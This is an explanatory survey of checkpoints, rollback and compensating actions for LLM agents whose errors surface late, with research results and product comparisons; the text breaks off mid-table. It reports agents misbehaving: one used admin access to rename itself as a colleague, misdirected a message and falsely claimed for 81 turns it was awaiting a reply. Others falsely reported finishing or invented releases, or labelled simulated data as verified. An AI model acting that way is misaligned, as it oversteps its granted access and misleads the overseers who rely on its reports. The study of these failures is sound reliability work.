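# Rollback, checkpoints and compensating actions for AI agents whose errors are found late

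## Agents, late-found errors and the three kinds of state they change

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, working on files, databases and online services. An agent can make a mistake that triggers no alarm and build on it for a long time before anyone notices. By then the mistake may have spread into records, messages and payments. Engineers can restore the system to a copy saved before the mistake, hold back risky actions until a check has passed, or take new actions that make up for the old ones. All three methods come from research on databases and distributed systems (computers that cooperate over a network), much of it from the 1970s and 1980s. That research dealt with programs that fail differently from language models.

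### How an agent works

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it depends on the software around it to change a file or send an email. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call this software the harness. At the start of a task, the harness sends the model a text containing instructions and a list of tools, which are functions the model can request, such as looking up a product or sending an email. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and gives its inputs. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model for its next decision. Each decision, with its tool call and result, is one step. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

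A model's context is the text it reads at each step, and the context window is the most text it can read at once. The agent works only from its context and what the model learned in training. If step 4 puts a false statement into the context, the model reads it again at every later step. In a long task the text outgrows the window, and the harness cuts the older parts or replaces them with a summary. The false statement can survive as one line of that summary after the document that contradicted it has been removed.

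Many agents discard their context when a task ends. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues call these agents episodic in *Always-On Agents* (2026). Other agents also have a stored memory, which consists of notes in a file or database that the harness loads into the context of later tasks. Memory saves an agent from working out the same things twice, but it also lets an error persist into later tasks. Ding and colleagues describe how a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because the memory search ranks the summary higher.

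### Crashes and semantic errors

The classical theory of recovery deals mostly with crashes, which stop the work at once. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) assumes fail-stop behaviour, in which a failing process loses whatever it had not written to durable storage and then stops, and it explicitly excludes other kinds of failure. This assumption makes recovery much simpler, because the operator knows roughly when the failure happened and can trust whatever the system saved before it.

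Neither of these holds for a semantic error, a wrong decision or output that is well formed and raises no error message. The agent simply carries on. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish halt failures, in which a service stops, from content failures, in which it delivers the wrong thing, and call an error latent until it is detected. In their terms, a semantic error starts out as a latent error of content. Detection latency is the time, or number of steps, between an error and its discovery.

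Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how often agents notice tool errors in 1,920 trials with six models on 24 simulated tasks. In most trials, one tool was broken and returned either an explicit error, such as a timeout, or a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60 percent. The agents treated the explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and the wrong value in 58.8%. The second figure overstates their ability to detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the tool had worked correctly. Kraishan then told two models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected, but their detection of wrong values did not improve (60.6% before, 59.6% after).

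Stronger models than Kraishan's also let silent errors through. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), three frontier models with no safeguard gave a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of the runs in which a service failed silently, with GPT-5.6 Sol having the highest rate. Instructing the models to run the check themselves cut the wrong answers to 4.5%, but it also cut their accuracy on tasks with no fault from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer.

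In both experiments the researchers planted the wrong value. Wang and colleagues instead studied errors that arose naturally, in 95 failed runs from public collections. In 42% of the runs, the original error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26% an agent made something up, and in 11% an agent misread or dropped information it had. Where the team could measure position within the run, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through and surfaced much later. Misread information took longest to surface, a median of 8.5 steps compared with 5 for made-up information, though the 8.5 comes from only ten runs. A language model annotated the runs and the team has not yet had people check its work, so the categories are less reliable than the percentages suggest.

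A small probability model in the same paper illustrates the effect. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond rescue. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability *r*, when someone finds and repairs the error, and passes beyond rescue with probability *b*. If *c* and *x* are the probabilities that the run is clean or contaminated now, then one step later they are (1 − *q*)*c* + *rx* and *qc* + (1 − *r* − *b*)*x*. Wang and colleagues set *q* to 0.03 and *b* to 0.05. With no repair, a run has about a 0.1 chance of still being rescuable after 100 steps. With *r* at 0.25, the chance is about 0.6, because five in six contaminations are repaired before the run passes beyond rescue. The numbers are illustrative, but the error rate per clean step is the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from finding and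 repairing errors.

A crash can also turn into a semantic error. Wang and colleagues found in their logs that a content filter at the model's provider had cut off 26 of 58 runs of one multi-agent system. In 25 of the 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, and the output alone gave no sign of this. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 incidents over eight weeks in one working agent system, uses "fail-plausible" for an internal error that comes out as fluent but false text. In four of those incidents, a model drew on material such as error logs and stale alerts to make confident false claims to the user, including reports of software releases that did not exist.

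### The price agent and its three kinds of state

In an invented example, an agent maintains the prices of an online shop. At step 4 it misreads the currency of a supplier's price list, which makes the shop's costs look too low. Its later work is correct apart from relying on these costs. By step 40 it has lowered 300 prices, issued 12 refunds to earlier customers who now seem to have overpaid, emailed 60 customers about the new prices and saved a memory note with the wrong currency. Nine customers have ordered at the wrong prices. The error is then found because a customer replies to an email to ask whether the price is right. A step takes about 30 seconds, so the detection latency is 36 steps, or 18 minutes. The last good state, meaning the most recent one that the error had not affected, is the state after step 3.

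The agent has changed three kinds of state. The first is its own state, which includes its context, now containing 36 steps of reasoning from a false premise, and its stored memory, which contains the wrong note. The second is the workspace, which the agent works on and the operator controls. Here it is the shop's price database. The third is the outside world, which is everything else, including the payment provider, the customers' inboxes and the customers themselves. A change the agent's actions make there is called an external effect, and rolling back the agent does not undo it.

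Which kind of state a database is depends on whether a given saved copy includes it, not on who owns the data. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a paper on how rollback can go wrong in agent systems, lists databases among the things that may lie outside a copy's recovery boundary, along with payment systems and mailboxes. The price database belongs to the workspace only if the operator can restore it.

A few external effects can matter more than many harmless steps. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed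 anything outside the agent. Returning the agent to its earlier state would leave both changes in place.

### Going back and going forward

A checkpoint is a saved copy of some of a system's state that an operator can restore later. It may hold only the agent's conversation so far, or also its files and running programs. In a rollback, the software replaces the parts of the current state that the checkpoint covers with the saved versions. *AgentRewind* (2026), for example, rolls back the agent's context and environment together, then gives the agent information from the abandoned attempt.

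A compensating action makes up for the effect of an earlier action without erasing the record of it. If a shop charges a customer twice, it can refund one charge, and the bank statement will then show both charges and the refund. Database researchers used such actions to build the saga, a method in which each part of a long task has its compensating action prepared in advance.

Rollback is backward recovery, because it returns the system to an earlier state. Forward recovery starts from the present state, damage included, and repairs it, and compensating actions belong here. Avižienis and colleagues write "rollforward" for forward recovery and point out that an operator can combine the two, trying rollback first and going forward if the error persists. (Their own term "compensation" means something different, namely enough built-in redundancy to mask an error.)

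For the price agent, the operator needs both. The table assumes a checkpoint taken before step 4 that covers the agent's context, its memory and the price database.

| Change by step 40 | Kind of state | Backward recovery | Forward recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning based on the wrong currency | Agent's own | Restores the context after step 3 | Adds a correction, but the old reasoning stays in the context |
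| One memory note | Agent's own | Removes the note | Corrects or deletes the note |
| 300 prices | Workspace | Restores the old prices | Recalculates each price |
| 12 refunds | Outside world | No effect | Asks the customers to pay the money back |
| 60 emails | Outside world | No effect | Sends a correction |
| 9 orders | Workspace and outside world | Deletes the records, leaves the payments | Honours the orders, or cancels them and returns the money |

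Rollback can fully undo 301 of the 382 changes that the operator can list. The other 81 involve other people, so forward recovery depends on what those people do. A customer may refuse to return a refund, and a correction email does not make the recipient forget the first one.

There is little evidence on how often restoring an earlier state fixes an error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, they judged that a restored agent would have repeated the error, because the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule. They based these judgements on logs and did not rerun the tasks. The runs were question answering and programming tasks in closed test environments, and in 92 of them no action touched a shared or third-party system. Agents that send refunds and emails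 do act on such systems, which makes their errors harder to undo.

Even in the workspace, restoring the whole database can erase other people's work along with the error. During the 18 minutes, a member of staff may have corrected a product description or marked an item as sold out. Recalculating the 300 prices leaves those changes alone, but the operator needs a reliable list of which prices the agent changed.

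The nine orders are the most awkward item because each lies in two kinds of state. The order record is a row in the shop's database, while the payment and the customer's expectation of a parcel are outside it. If the operator restores the whole database to its state at step 3, the nine rows disappear, but the nine customers have still paid, and the shop has lost its own record of whom to write to.

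## Finding out when the error happened

To roll the price agent back, the operator has to pick a checkpoint from before the agent misread the currency at step 4. The customer's question at step 40 suggests that a price is wrong but doesn't show when the error happened, so someone has to trace the problem back to step 4.

### Occurrence, symptom and detection

An error occurs at the step where it enters the system's state. Its first visible symptom is the earliest output that could show a reader something is wrong. It is detected when a person or a program notices it. The price agent's error occurs at step 4, and the operator detects it at step 40. If the agent had printed a summary at step 11 in which the profit on this supplier's goods had jumped overnight, that summary would be the first visible symptom, and nobody would have read it for 29 steps.

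Agents often fail to act on evidence of an error in the log. In 68 of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. The agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the contradiction and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified.

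Noticing a problem is also easier than finding its cause. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had six agents that operate desktop computers resume their own failed runs up to 25 steps after the original mistake, without warning them about it. Agents completed the task in 15.6% of runs when they recognised that something was wrong, compared with 12.2% when they did not. They often noticed the problem but left the damaged files as they were. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so the one that revealed the mistake was out of view when they resumed 25 steps after it. Compared with resuming after 20 steps, GPT 5.5 then noticed errors more often (21.0% of runs, up from 16.2%) but completed fewer tasks in three tries (18.9%, down from 25.5%). Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences had become easier to see while the cause had become harder to reconstruct.

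Detection latency in steps can differ greatly from latency in clock time. The price agent's 36 steps took 18 minutes. If the agent had finished on a Friday evening and the customer had written on Monday, the latency would still be 36 steps, but almost three days would have passed. By contrast, a group of agents working in parallel can take hundreds of steps in a few minutes. The number of steps indicates how much of the agent's own work may depend on the error. Clock time is a better guide to what other people have done in the meantime and whether the operator still has a checkpoint from before the error. In some incidents, the error goes undetected for weeks.

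### The distance from error to symptom

Few researchers have measured how long an agent's error stays invisible. In 619 failed runs, Hu and colleagues marked the step that caused the failure and the first step at which the error became evident. The median distance was 17 steps. The error became evident in 602 of the runs, and in 361 of those only at the last step. In one run, a user asked for his usual restaurant order. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3, and the error became evident at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

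Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents and added a third marker, the lock-in point, after which the agent made no successful correction. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, half had reached lock-in by about step 12, and half had shown an observable sign of the error by about step 16. So in many runs the first sign came too late to help, although in others it came before lock-in.

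Wang and colleagues found a shorter distance, with a median of 5.5 steps and a maximum of 126, but many of their runs had only about ten steps. They also counted the final wrong answer as the symptom, even when contradicting evidence had appeared earlier in the log.

All these figures come from benchmark runs, which end with an automatic test that reveals the failure. A shop has no such test, and there is little evidence on how long errors go unnoticed in ordinary use. A distance in steps cannot be converted into hours or days.

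### Locating the faulty step in the log

The usual way to find where an error began is to read the log. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made this a task for language models, which they call automated failure attribution. They define an error at step *t* as decisive if the run would have succeeded with the same earlier steps, a correct action at *t*, and a correct continuation from there. The task is to find the earliest decisive error.

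The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents cooperate to answer questions. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the step where the error happened, and each was unsure about 15 to 30% of the labels. When GPT-4o was given the whole log at once, it identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases. It found the exact step most often, in 14.2% of cases, when it was given one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. Random guessing would have found the step in about 11.6% of cases, because most of the logs have at most ten steps. On logs of more than 90 steps, the accuracy of every method fell to nearly zero.

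*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the scores for identifying the agent and the step measure different things, because an agent may act many times in a run and a guess can name the right agent but the wrong step. Knowing the agent helps an engineer decide which component to fix, but an operator needs to know the step to choose a checkpoint.

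Newer models and methods do better on Who&When. On its harder, hand-built systems, *FALAT* (2026), a method that follows the dependencies between steps, found the exact step in 29.1% of runs, compared with 17.0% for an earlier method. Longer runs remain difficult. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs, labelled by people and averaging 156 recorded steps. Five existing methods, including FALAT, found the exact step in 30.4 to 36.4% of the Who&When runs but in only 2.8 to 13.2% of the new ones. The tasks also differ, so length may not be the whole explanation. The team's own method found the exact step in 24.1% of the new runs and the responsible role in 51.1%, though always naming the most common role would have been correct in 40.3%.

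*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on finding the first mistake in long runs. The highest scores were 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer-use tasks. A much smaller model that the team trained on human labels did better than all six.

People also often disagree about which step the error happened at. In *LongRCA Bench*, two annotators chose the same step in 40.3% of comparisons, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Other teams report much better agreement, such as 85.8% in *CUADebug* (2026), but some figures leave out the hardest cases. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), for example, had three people label 110 coding runs and kept only the 86 on which at least two of them agreed. Models disagree too. In *ReCast* (2026), three leading models judged 1,496 failed runs, and no two models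 agreed on 384 of those runs.

Part of the trouble may be that many failures have no single decisive step. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the state at many points along each run, and restarted the agent from each point 8 to 32 times. The share of restarts that succeeded estimates the agent's chance of success at that point. In 17 runs, a single drop in that chance accounted for at least half of the total loss. In the other 30, the chance fell over several steps.

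They also asked four models, including GPT-6 Astra, to find the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step where the chance of success fell most, and the chance of success did not fall at 64 of the 95 labelled steps that the team tested. It also did not fall at five of ten steps labelled by a human annotator. The models were answering a slightly different question, since the first mistake need not be the one that lowers the chance of success most. The experiment also covered one kind of task, and even the full procedure identified the exact step with the largest drop in only 28% of simulated repeats.

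Rolling back too far is much less harmful than not rolling back far enough. If the operator returns the price agent to the start of the task instead of to step 3, the agent repeats three steps, which takes 90 seconds. If the operator returns it to step 4, the wrong currency is still there. Of the 162 steps that the four models named in Shen and colleagues' experiment, 88 came after the largest drop. Human labels can also be late. In 37 of 88 Who&When runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin before the step that the human experts had marked, by a median of three steps, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption. An operator who works from a log should therefore go back somewhat further than the suspected step.

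### Searching the saved states

The operator can also test the checkpoints. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2018) studied silent data corruption in supercomputers, such as flipped bits in memory. They observe that without a way to verify a state, it is unclear when the error occurred and which checkpoint is still valid. In their basic procedure, the system loads the newest checkpoint, tests it, and goes back one checkpoint at a time until one passes. They mention binary search (bisection) as a way to reduce the work.

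Suppose the operator has a checkpoint from the start of the price agent's task and one after each of the 40 steps. The first is good and the last is bad. Bisection tests the state in the middle, keeps the half that still runs from a good state to a bad one, and repeats. The states after steps 20, 10 and 5 fail, the states after steps 2 and 3 pass, and the state after step 4 fails, so the error happened in step 4 and the last good state is the one after step 3. The search takes six tests because the error could be in any of 40 steps, and five tests can distinguish only 32 possibilities while six can distinguish 64. Going back one state at a time from step 39 would take 37 tests. If the error were in step 39, going back would take only two tests, and bisection would still take six.

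One wrong test result sends a bisection into the wrong half for good. If each test is independently right 90% of the time, all six are right only 53% of the time. Bisection also works badly when a model relies on its own judgement of the log instead of testing the saved states. In *LongRCA Bench*, this method found the exact step in 3.4% of runs.

The search also needs a state for every step it visits. If only a few were saved, the operator has to rebuild the others by rerunning the recorded commands. Shen and colleagues rebuilt the states exactly for 70 of 94 runs. The other 24 printed values that changed between executions.

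### When a bad state does not stay bad

Bisection finds the first bad state only if every later state is also bad. The price agent meets this condition if the test checks the costs the agent is working from, since nobody corrects them before step 40. If the test checks the prices in the database instead, and the agent first changes a price at step 8, the states after steps 4 to 7 pass, and the search returns the state after step 7 as the last good one. The agent's context in that state still contains the wrong currency, so after the rollback the agent lowers the same prices again.

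When a run contains two independent errors, the step a test identifies depends on which errors it can detect. Suppose the agent also applies a discount twice at step 22, and a customer asks about that discount. A test for the discount passes through step 21, so the operator restores a state that still contains the wrong currency. A test for both errors leads back to step 3. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs, and eight of these second faults were in the harness.

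Errors can cancel each other. Suppose the wrong currency makes the costs a fifth too low, and at step 15 the agent adds a 25% import duty that does not apply. The costs are now right by accident, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. At step 31 the agent notices that the duty is wrong and removes it. A test that compares the costs with last month's fails at steps 4 to 14, passes at steps 15 to 30, and fails again from step 31.

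Bisection tests the states after steps 20 and 30, which pass, and then those after steps 35, 32 and 31, which fail. It identifies step 31 as the error, although that was the only correct action of the three. Testing backward from the end, one state at a time, leads to the same step. Both searches always find a step where a passing state became a failing one, but there may have been an earlier such step. Testing forward from the start would stop at step 4, after four tests, but it takes many more tests in a long run with a late error.

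Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, so a bad state in the middle of a run does not always lead to a bad result.

### Testing an unfinished state

A test that recognises a bad final result may be useless halfway through the task. Suppose the shop has a program that checks whether every price on the supplier's list is up to date. It would report a failure after step 20 of a correct run, because the agent would not have reached the remaining prices. Similarly, in coding tasks, a test for a bug fails until the agent has written the fix, whether or not the agent is on the right track.

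The same kind of test can also pass a state that is already bad. After step 4 every price in the database is still correct, and the error exists only in the agent's context. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the step with the largest drop was usually one where the agent only read something, and in 35 of 47 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. Reading a file doesn't change it, so no test of the files can distinguish the state before the step from the state after it.

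Shen and colleagues avoided this by letting the agent continue from each state and applying the final test to the finished work. They needed an average of 331 continuations per failed run, which is practical when the whole task runs inside a closed test environment. Each continuation of the price agent would send real refunds and emails unless the operator replaced those services with simulated ones.

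Comparing the costs recorded at each step with the supplier's price list takes less work. But the operator can write that test only after someone has worked out that the currency is the problem, which is not clear from the customer's question alone.

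## What a checkpoint saves and what it leaves out

Once the operator has traced the price agent's error to step 4, they need to find out what the checkpoint from after step 3 contains. The part of the state that a checkpoint restores is its recovery boundary. Anything outside the boundary stays as it was at step 40, or disappears if the program that held it has stopped. *Safe to Resume?* examined twelve agent systems and found three common boundaries. Some systems save only the framework's record of the run, some save the files the agent works on, and some save the whole sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's commands run.

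### The framework's record of the run

Developers often build the harness with a framework, a software library that supplies the agent loop and can save its state. In LangChain's framework, LangGraph, the developer describes the agent as a graph. Each node does one piece of work, such as calling the model or running a tool, and LangGraph runs the nodes in rounds called super-steps. It saves a checkpoint at the end of every super-step, according to its documentation page *Checkpointers*. A graph that runs node A and then node B produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, one with A's output and one with B's.

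Each checkpoint holds the messages and results so far and the names of the nodes due to run next. LangGraph can write it to a database, under an identifier for the run. To go back, the developer picks an earlier checkpoint. LangGraph then skips the nodes that ran before that checkpoint, because it already has their results, and reruns the later ones, including their model calls and requests to other services.

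The developer also chooses when LangGraph writes checkpoints to storage. In "exit" mode it writes only when the run ends or pauses for a person. In "async" mode it writes while the next step is running, so a crash can lose the latest checkpoint. In "sync" mode, according to LangChain's *Durability*, the Python version finishes writing before the next step starts, but in JavaScript the next step can start first. Losing the latest checkpoint hardly matters when someone finds an error late. "Exit" mode is a bigger problem because it saves no intermediate states for a bisection to test.

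*Safe to Resume?* describes checkpoints in CrewAI, a framework for groups of cooperating agents, as records of task progress, outputs and the agents' memory, stored in a JSON file or a small database. After a restore, CrewAI skips the tasks that the checkpoint lists as complete.

Neither framework saves the files or databases that the agent's tools have changed. If the operator restores the price agent's context to step 3, the agent loses the record of its mistake, but the database still holds 300 wrong prices, which the agent will treat as the shop's existing prices.

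### The workspace files

Coding agents usually save the project's files, often with Git, the program that most software projects already use to keep versions of their code. They write the saved versions to a second, hidden Git repository, which keeps them out of the project's own history. (Git's word for a saved version is "commit", but it is a checkpoint in the sense used here.)

*Safe to Resume?* describes the checkpoints of two agents. Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, saves every file in the workspace, and its user can restore the files, the task history, or both. Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, saves the project's files except those larger than 10 MB. When a user rolls back, Hermes restores the files from the chosen checkpoint but removes only the most recent turn of the conversation. If the files go back ten turns, nine of those turns remain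 in the conversation.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has narrower checkpoints that save only the files it changes with its file-editing tools. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, rewinding undoes a shell command's changes only in files that an editing tool had also modified. If the agent corrects one file with an editing tool and then runs a shell command that rewrites 300 others, rewinding restores only the first file. Rewinding also leaves in place most edits by the user, by other sessions and by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. It skips links to files stored elsewhere and shows a warning.

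Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, has two ways to return to an earlier state, and they restore different things. Google's *Checkpointing* describes an optional feature, which the user must switch on, that saves all the project's files in a hidden Git repository and also saves the conversation and the tool call that was about to run. Restoring a checkpoint brings back the files and the conversation and proposes the tool call again, so that the user can run it, change it or ignore it. Google's *Rewind* describes a separate command that reverts edits made by the agent's editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands or by the user.

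GitHub made the opposite choice for Copilot CLI. Its documentation warns that rewinding returns the entire workspace to the saved state, which reverts the user's manual edits and the results of shell commands and deletes every file created since. In the command-line agent Kiro, rewinding starts a new conversation from an earlier turn and leaves the files unchanged, according to Kiro's *Rewind*. All four products call this operation rewinding, so a user who switches between them may leave an error in place or lose work by mistake.

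### The whole sandbox

A checkpoint of the sandbox saves its files and the memory of its running programs. The memory matters if, for example, the agent has started a database server or loaded data into a Python session. E2B, which runs sandboxes in the cloud, briefly pauses the sandbox while it saves the files and memory. Restoring starts a new sandbox from the saved state rather than rewinding the old one, and a developer can start several from the same checkpoint.

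Even a checkpoint of the sandbox may leave out the agent's own state. In many systems the harness runs on another computer and only sends commands into the sandbox, so the checkpoint doesn't include the conversation.

Without a saved sandbox, an operator has to rerun the recorded actions in a fresh one, which is slower. In *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate phone and desktop programs, and saved the agents' environments along the way. Restoring a checkpoint took about 3 seconds in both test environments, while repeating ten steps took 11.3 seconds in one and 15.7 in the other. The researchers warn that repeated actions can drift from the original run when a program loads at a different speed the second time.

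Saving a whole sandbox takes time too. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) ran E2B's software on their own server and measured an average of 1.07 seconds per checkpoint, during which the agent could not respond. An agent that saves after every action waits this long each time. CRAB, another research system, avoids some of this delay by choosing how much to save based on the effects of the agent's actions, which it observes with a small program in the operating system's kernel.

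The products also differ in when they save and how long they keep what they save. The details for CrewAI, Cline, Hermes and E2B, and the absence of a limit in LangGraph, come from *Safe to Resume?*. The other details come from the makers' documentation.

| System | When it saves | How long it keeps checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | After every super-step | No default limit |
| CrewAI | When a task ends, unless the developer chooses other events | No limit unless the developer sets one |
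| Cline | After file changes and terminal commands | No default limit |
| Hermes | Before file changes and commands it recognises as destructive, if switched on | 20 per project and 500 MB in total, by default |
| Claude Code | At every user prompt | Files for the latest 100 in a session, until about 30 days after the session last saved one |
| Gemini CLI | Before a tool changes files, if switched on | No stated limit |
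| E2B | When the developer's program requests it | Until someone deletes them |

Hermes saves each directory at most once per conversation turn. An agent that changes files every turn therefore uses up the 20 checkpoints within 20 turns, and Hermes can no longer undo an error older than that.

### How DeltaBox makes checkpoints cheap

DeltaBox saves only the changes since the last checkpoint, because little changes between checkpoints. In the coding runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, a step changed on average 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox uses different methods to save file and memory changes.

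For files, DeltaBox uses a stack of layers in which only the top one is writable. When a program reads a file, it gets the version nearest the top. When it changes a file, the new version goes into the top layer and the old one stays in the layer below. To save a checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. To roll back, it discards the layers added since the checkpoint and adds a new empty one. If the price agent kept its prices in a file and DeltaBox froze the layer after step 3, every later price change would be in the layers above, and removing them would restore the prices from step 3 without copying anything.

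Linux's layered file system fixed its stack of layers when it was mounted, and changing the stack later meant restarting programs that had files open. Dong and colleagues modified it so that the stack can change while the agent is running. The switch takes 0.19 milliseconds, however many steps the operator goes back. They also changed it so that a small edit to a large file copies only the changed 4 KB blocks.

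DeltaBox saves the contents of memory by forking the agent's process at each checkpoint, which means the operating system duplicates the process while it runs. The duplicate shares the original's memory at first, and the system copies a page of memory only when one of the two changes it. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate. To roll back, it stops the current process, forks the frozen one and runs the new copy, so the operator can return to the same frozen process again. DeltaBox also writes the process to disk in the background, as a slower backup in case it has discarded the frozen copy to free memory. Without a limit on frozen copies, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints.

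A forked process gets only one of the original's threads (strands of work that a program runs in parallel) and no usable copy of its network connections. DeltaBox therefore keeps the connections to the model in a separate process. If the agent still has other threads running at a checkpoint, DeltaBox relies on the disk copy alone.

DeltaBox took an average of 10.83 milliseconds to make a checkpoint and 1.86 milliseconds to restore one, or 9.29 milliseconds from the disk copy. It made the checkpoints while the model was writing its next reply, so the agent did not have to wait for them. Dong and colleagues measured these times by replaying recorded runs in which a coding agent tried many fixes for bugs in Python projects, going back to an earlier state whenever it switched to another attempt. The runs averaged about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. Each sandbox had 4 virtual processors and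 8 GB of memory, on a 96-core server with fast solid-state storage.

In the same test, E2B's software took 425 milliseconds per restore, and copying the files and repeating the recorded commands took 14.2 seconds. E2B is slower than DeltaBox partly because it saves a whole virtual machine, whereas DeltaBox saves only processes and one project's files inside the machine, without the operating system kernel. If an agent installed a program elsewhere in the machine, DeltaBox would not remove it. The DeltaBox team also compared its own design with others on a task that requires constant restores. An operator who restores once, after finding an error late, gains little from saving 400 milliseconds, but benefits because checkpoints after every action become practical.

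### Parts from different moments

DeltaBox's files and memory must be restored together. Otherwise, the running process may still have in memory the contents of files that no longer exist, or it may resume with files that have changed since it last read them. DeltaBox therefore saves only when the agent has finished an action and no file is half-written, and it makes a checkpoint available only after saving both parts. After a restore, the agent receives no command until both parts are back.

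Many products let users restore the files and the conversation separately, which is useful when a user wants the old files back but wants the agent to remember what it tried. Google notes that after reverting only the code, the user may need to tell the model that the files have changed. Otherwise the agent keeps working from a conversation in which its edits still exist.

*Safe to Resume?* demonstrates a serious failure in Hermes, whose checkpoints cover the files and very little of the conversation. A user asks an agent to remove malicious code from a software repository, check the result and release it. The agent removes the code, runs a security scan and records that it passed. Then something unrelated fails, and the user restores the files from a checkpoint saved just before the clean-up. This brings back the malicious code, but the agent still has the record of the passed scan, so it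 releases the malicious version as verified. The checkpoint was intact and the scan result was genuine, but the scan had checked the cleaned files, not the restored ones.

In one general model, an agent system consists of several components that change separately, such as the conversation, the memory and the workspace. A rollback returns every component the checkpoint covers to its saved state. A component the checkpoint doesn't cover may keep its present state, restart from an earlier one, or be restored from another source. The outside world stays as it is.

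If the price agent's checkpoint from after step 3 covers only the context, a rollback returns the context to step 3 but leaves the memory note, the prices and the outside world at step 40. The agent was never in this combination of states. If *K* contains the context, the memory and the database, only the outside world is still at step 40. The researchers call the missing property execution continuity, which means that whatever carries over a rollback should fit together as it would in some valid run without one.

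### Five ways a rollback can go wrong

The researchers used this model to identify five failure modes, none of which requires a damaged checkpoint or a fault in the restoring software.

In *incomplete internal state coverage*, the checkpoint lacks something that the resumed work depends on. In the malware case, the missing part is newer than the restored part, but it can also be older. Suppose an agent checks a configuration file in a temporary workspace and the framework records the file as valid. After a crash, the system rebuilds the workspace from its original template, and the agent puts an unchecked file into use.

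In an *inconsistent checkpoint state*, the checkpoint includes all the parts, but they come from different moments. For example, an agent repairs a faulty file and tests it. The restored conversation includes the passed test, but the restored files predate the repair. Under the researchers' causal criterion, if a saved state reflects some event, the other saved states must reflect the events that led to it. Here the conversation reflects the test, but the files do not reflect the repair that led to it.

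In *external state mismatch*, the checkpoint was right when the system saved it, but the world has changed since. For example, an agent might restore a list of employees who may receive confidential documents after one of them has left the company. None of the systems in the study generally rechecks such information when it restores a checkpoint.

In *unbound nondeterministic replay*, the agent repeats an operation and gets a different result, and nothing links the new result to the old one. For example, an agent runs a random selection of tests on a program. The first selection reveals a defect, but the run fails before the agent records it. After the rollback, the second selection misses the defect and the agent releases the program.

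An *unrecorded external effect* occurs when a rollback deletes the agent's record of something it did in the outside world. For example, an agent obtains an access key for a cloud service and is then rolled back to a state before the request. It requests a second key and manages only that one, while the first stays valid but untracked. An agent may also send a payment twice.

### How often the failures occur

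To see how common these failures are, the researchers ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B, for a total of 1,735 runs, all using DeepSeek-V4. Of these tasks, 241 were command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, and 106 came from AgentBench and involved an operating system, a database or a simulated household. LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes and Cline saved checkpoints at their usual points, and the researchers set E2B to save one after every tool call.

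After each run finished, a group of language-model agents reconstructed which state every action had read or changed and flagged possible failures. To check whether a failure really occurred, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from the run with the system's own restore function and repeated later actions where necessary. They counted a failure only if it affected something that could change the outcome of the task. The researchers also labelled every case by hand and found that 98.7% of the failures the agents reported were real and that the agents had missed very few.

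The table gives the share of runs in which each failure occurred, calculated from the counts in *Safe to Resume?*.

| System | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent checkpoint | External mismatch | Nondeterministic replay | Unrecorded effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
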